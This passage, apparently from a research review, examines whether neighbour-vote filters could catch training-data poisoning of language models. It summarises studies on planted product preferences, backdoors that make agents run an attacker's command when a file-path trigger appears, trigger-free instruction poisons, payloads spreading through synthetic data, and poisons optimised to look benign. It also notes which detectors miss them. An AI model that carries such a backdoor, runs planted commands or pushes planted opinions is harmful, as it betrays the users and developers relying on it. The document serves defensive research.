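Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the lowest poisoning rate they tested, 0.001% of tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% without poison. That rate corresponds to about 10,000 comments of average length. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 2.

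A neighbour vote on whole pages would probably miss these comments. A planted comment makes up less than 4% of a 1,000-word page about gardening, so the page's neighbours would still be gardening pages with the same topic and quality tags.

Embedding each comment separately would make the planted text easier to see, and each comment could be labelled with the company it favours. But a vote among neighbours on these labels would remove whichever opinion is less common among similar comments. The filter would delete the honest comments if planted ones outnumbered them, and otherwise it would delete the planted comments along with every sincere comment that agreed with them.

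Graf and colleagues suggest using the source of the text instead. Developers could strip comments before training, treat pages as riskier if anyone can post on them without an account, or compare copies of a page from different dates. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In their tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

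### Backdoors in ordinary technical prose

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour in models that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made a model issue the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then fine-tuned it on clean data in three stages.

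The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The table gives the share of prompts for which the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates are much higher than they would be for a single attempt, because the attacker is allowed 32. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. Still, an agent that handles many requests gives the attacker many attempts.

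Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger. The other was technical documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were part of a system's normal operation. With the file-path trigger, the documents gave the 4-billion-parameter model its success rate of 92.7%, while the imitated conversations gave only 3.2%. This makes defence harder, because conversation transcripts would be easier than technical documents to pick out from web pages.

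The full attack used about 500,000 documents, or about 50 on each of 10,000 technical topics. Suppose the corpus also has 1,000 honest documents on each topic and the encoder mixes the two evenly. Ten neighbours would then include about 0.5 poisoned documents on average, too few to outvote the honest ones. The filter would still miss the poisoned documents, because their topic and quality tags would agree with those of their honest neighbours.

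The command itself is the part that differs. The poisons shared one command across thousands of unrelated topics, so a search for commands that recur in unlikely places might expose them. The search would also find popular installation commands, which someone would have to separate from the poisons.

Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need nearly perfect recall, and their results support this. Removing 99% of 500,000 poisons would leave 5,000. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisons, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts.

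### Instruction poisons without a trigger

Fine-tuning sets are small, so an attacker needs only a handful of examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. The poisoned examples all answered one kind of request, such as writing a poem from a title, and each answer mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as Guatemala. The task itself was the only trigger.

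For 11 of the 12 models tested, the most effective version of the attack worked more than 70% of the time. The average success rate over all versions and models was 38.8%. On other tasks, the models mentioned the chosen subject in less than 0.5% of answers on average, so a general test would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

The clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so the only poems written from titles were poisons. A poison's nine nearest neighbours would probably be the other nine poisons. If each example were labelled with the name of its task, all ten would have the same label. If the label were whether the example mentions Guatemala, a vote with k = 19 or more could remove the poisons, because at least ten neighbours would come from other tasks. But the defender would have to guess the subject first, and the same vote would delete a small set of clean questions about Guatemala.

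Some versions of the attack used a category instead of a single word. In one, the ten poisons contained seven different years. The trained models used an average of 39 different years, and 82% of the years in their answers had not appeared in the poisons. A filter that looked for one repeated word would therefore miss what the poisons had in common.

A defender with clean examples of the same task would be in a better position. If the data included 200 ordinary poems, a poisoned example's neighbours would include poems that never mention the attacker's subject. But a neighbour vote could use that difference only if the examples had labels that recorded it.

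The fine-tuning method also made a large difference. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 4.7% when Sun and colleagues trained the whole model. They attribute the difference to LoRA concentrating the effect of the poisons, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, so the fully trained models may have learned less from ten examples.

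### Payloads inside ordinary answers

An attacker can also poison the data without adding separate examples. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) inserted the attacker's text into otherwise normal answers to make the poison spread through synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another.

Standalone poisons spread poorly because they concern a narrow topic. At most 0.24% of the questions in the collections examined related to the poisoned topics, so the questions rarely prompted a poisoned model to repeat the attacker's message. The message appeared in at most 1.1% of the synthetic answers in three tests with standalone poisons, compared with 62% to 88% with one version of the embedded attack.

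Poisons from the two designs would also have different neighbours. Standalone poisons on one narrow topic would form a tight group, which can win a neighbour vote. An embedded message leaves most of the host example unchanged, so an answer about baking bread would still lie among other answers about bread and match them in topic, quality and general form.

Splitting answers into sentences might help. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the examples in datasets of 4,000 or 5,000, so the same message appeared in 80 to 100 answers. Even when they used a language model to blend the message in, they added text around it and left its wording unchanged. A search for repeated sentences could probably find it, although an attacker could then vary the wording.

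One detector looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is. In tests, it caught 87% of messages inserted at random points, but only 29% when the positions were chosen carefully and the surrounding text was smoothed. In both cases it also flagged 13.6% of clean examples. If 2% of a data set were poisoned with the carefully placed messages, only about 4% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned.

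### Other detectors on instruction data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of a neighbour filter. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a collection of mathematics problems and solutions. They ran three anomaly detectors on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together. One detector used dense text embeddings, but none used a vote among neighbours' labels.

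Most of the nine combinations caught no poisons. The best, which learned what normal responses look like, had an F1 of 0.378 and missed more than half the poisons. The researchers say the poisons were hard to detect because they resembled ordinary examples on the same subject and contained nothing garbled or harmful. A neighbour vote on topic would have the same difficulty, but a vote on some other label might do better or worse.

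Embeddings are more useful once a defender knows the trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) ranked training examples by their embedding distance from test examples that contain the trigger. Finding 42 of the 50 poisons this way meant inspecting 1,555 examples. Ranking by how unnatural the text looked found only 18 poisons in the first 622 examples, about 9% of the training data. Distance worked better for most of the poisons, but a defender can use it only after suspecting that trigger.

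### Harmful effects from innocuous examples

All these substitutes for a label assume that a bad example is wrong or unusual in some way. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a chosen prompt although the prompt never appeared in its training data. A search for the prompt would find nothing, and a vote could catch the documents that taught the response only if they disagreed with their neighbours in some other way.

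An attacker can also select examples that look harmless. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated search in which judges score each candidate and a language model proposes changes to it. One of the scores is for benignness. The model is told that this is usually the weaker score, so many of its proposed changes aim to raise it. Data from such a search should be harder to catch with any filter that relies on examples looking suspicious. In the Phantom Transfer experiments described earlier, poisoned text survived four embedding-based defences.

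Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even without an attacker, when every example is benign. If the examples are helpful answers to harmless questions, each one and all its neighbours are correctly labelled "complies", so the filter would keep them all. To detect the damage, a developer would have to test the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning.
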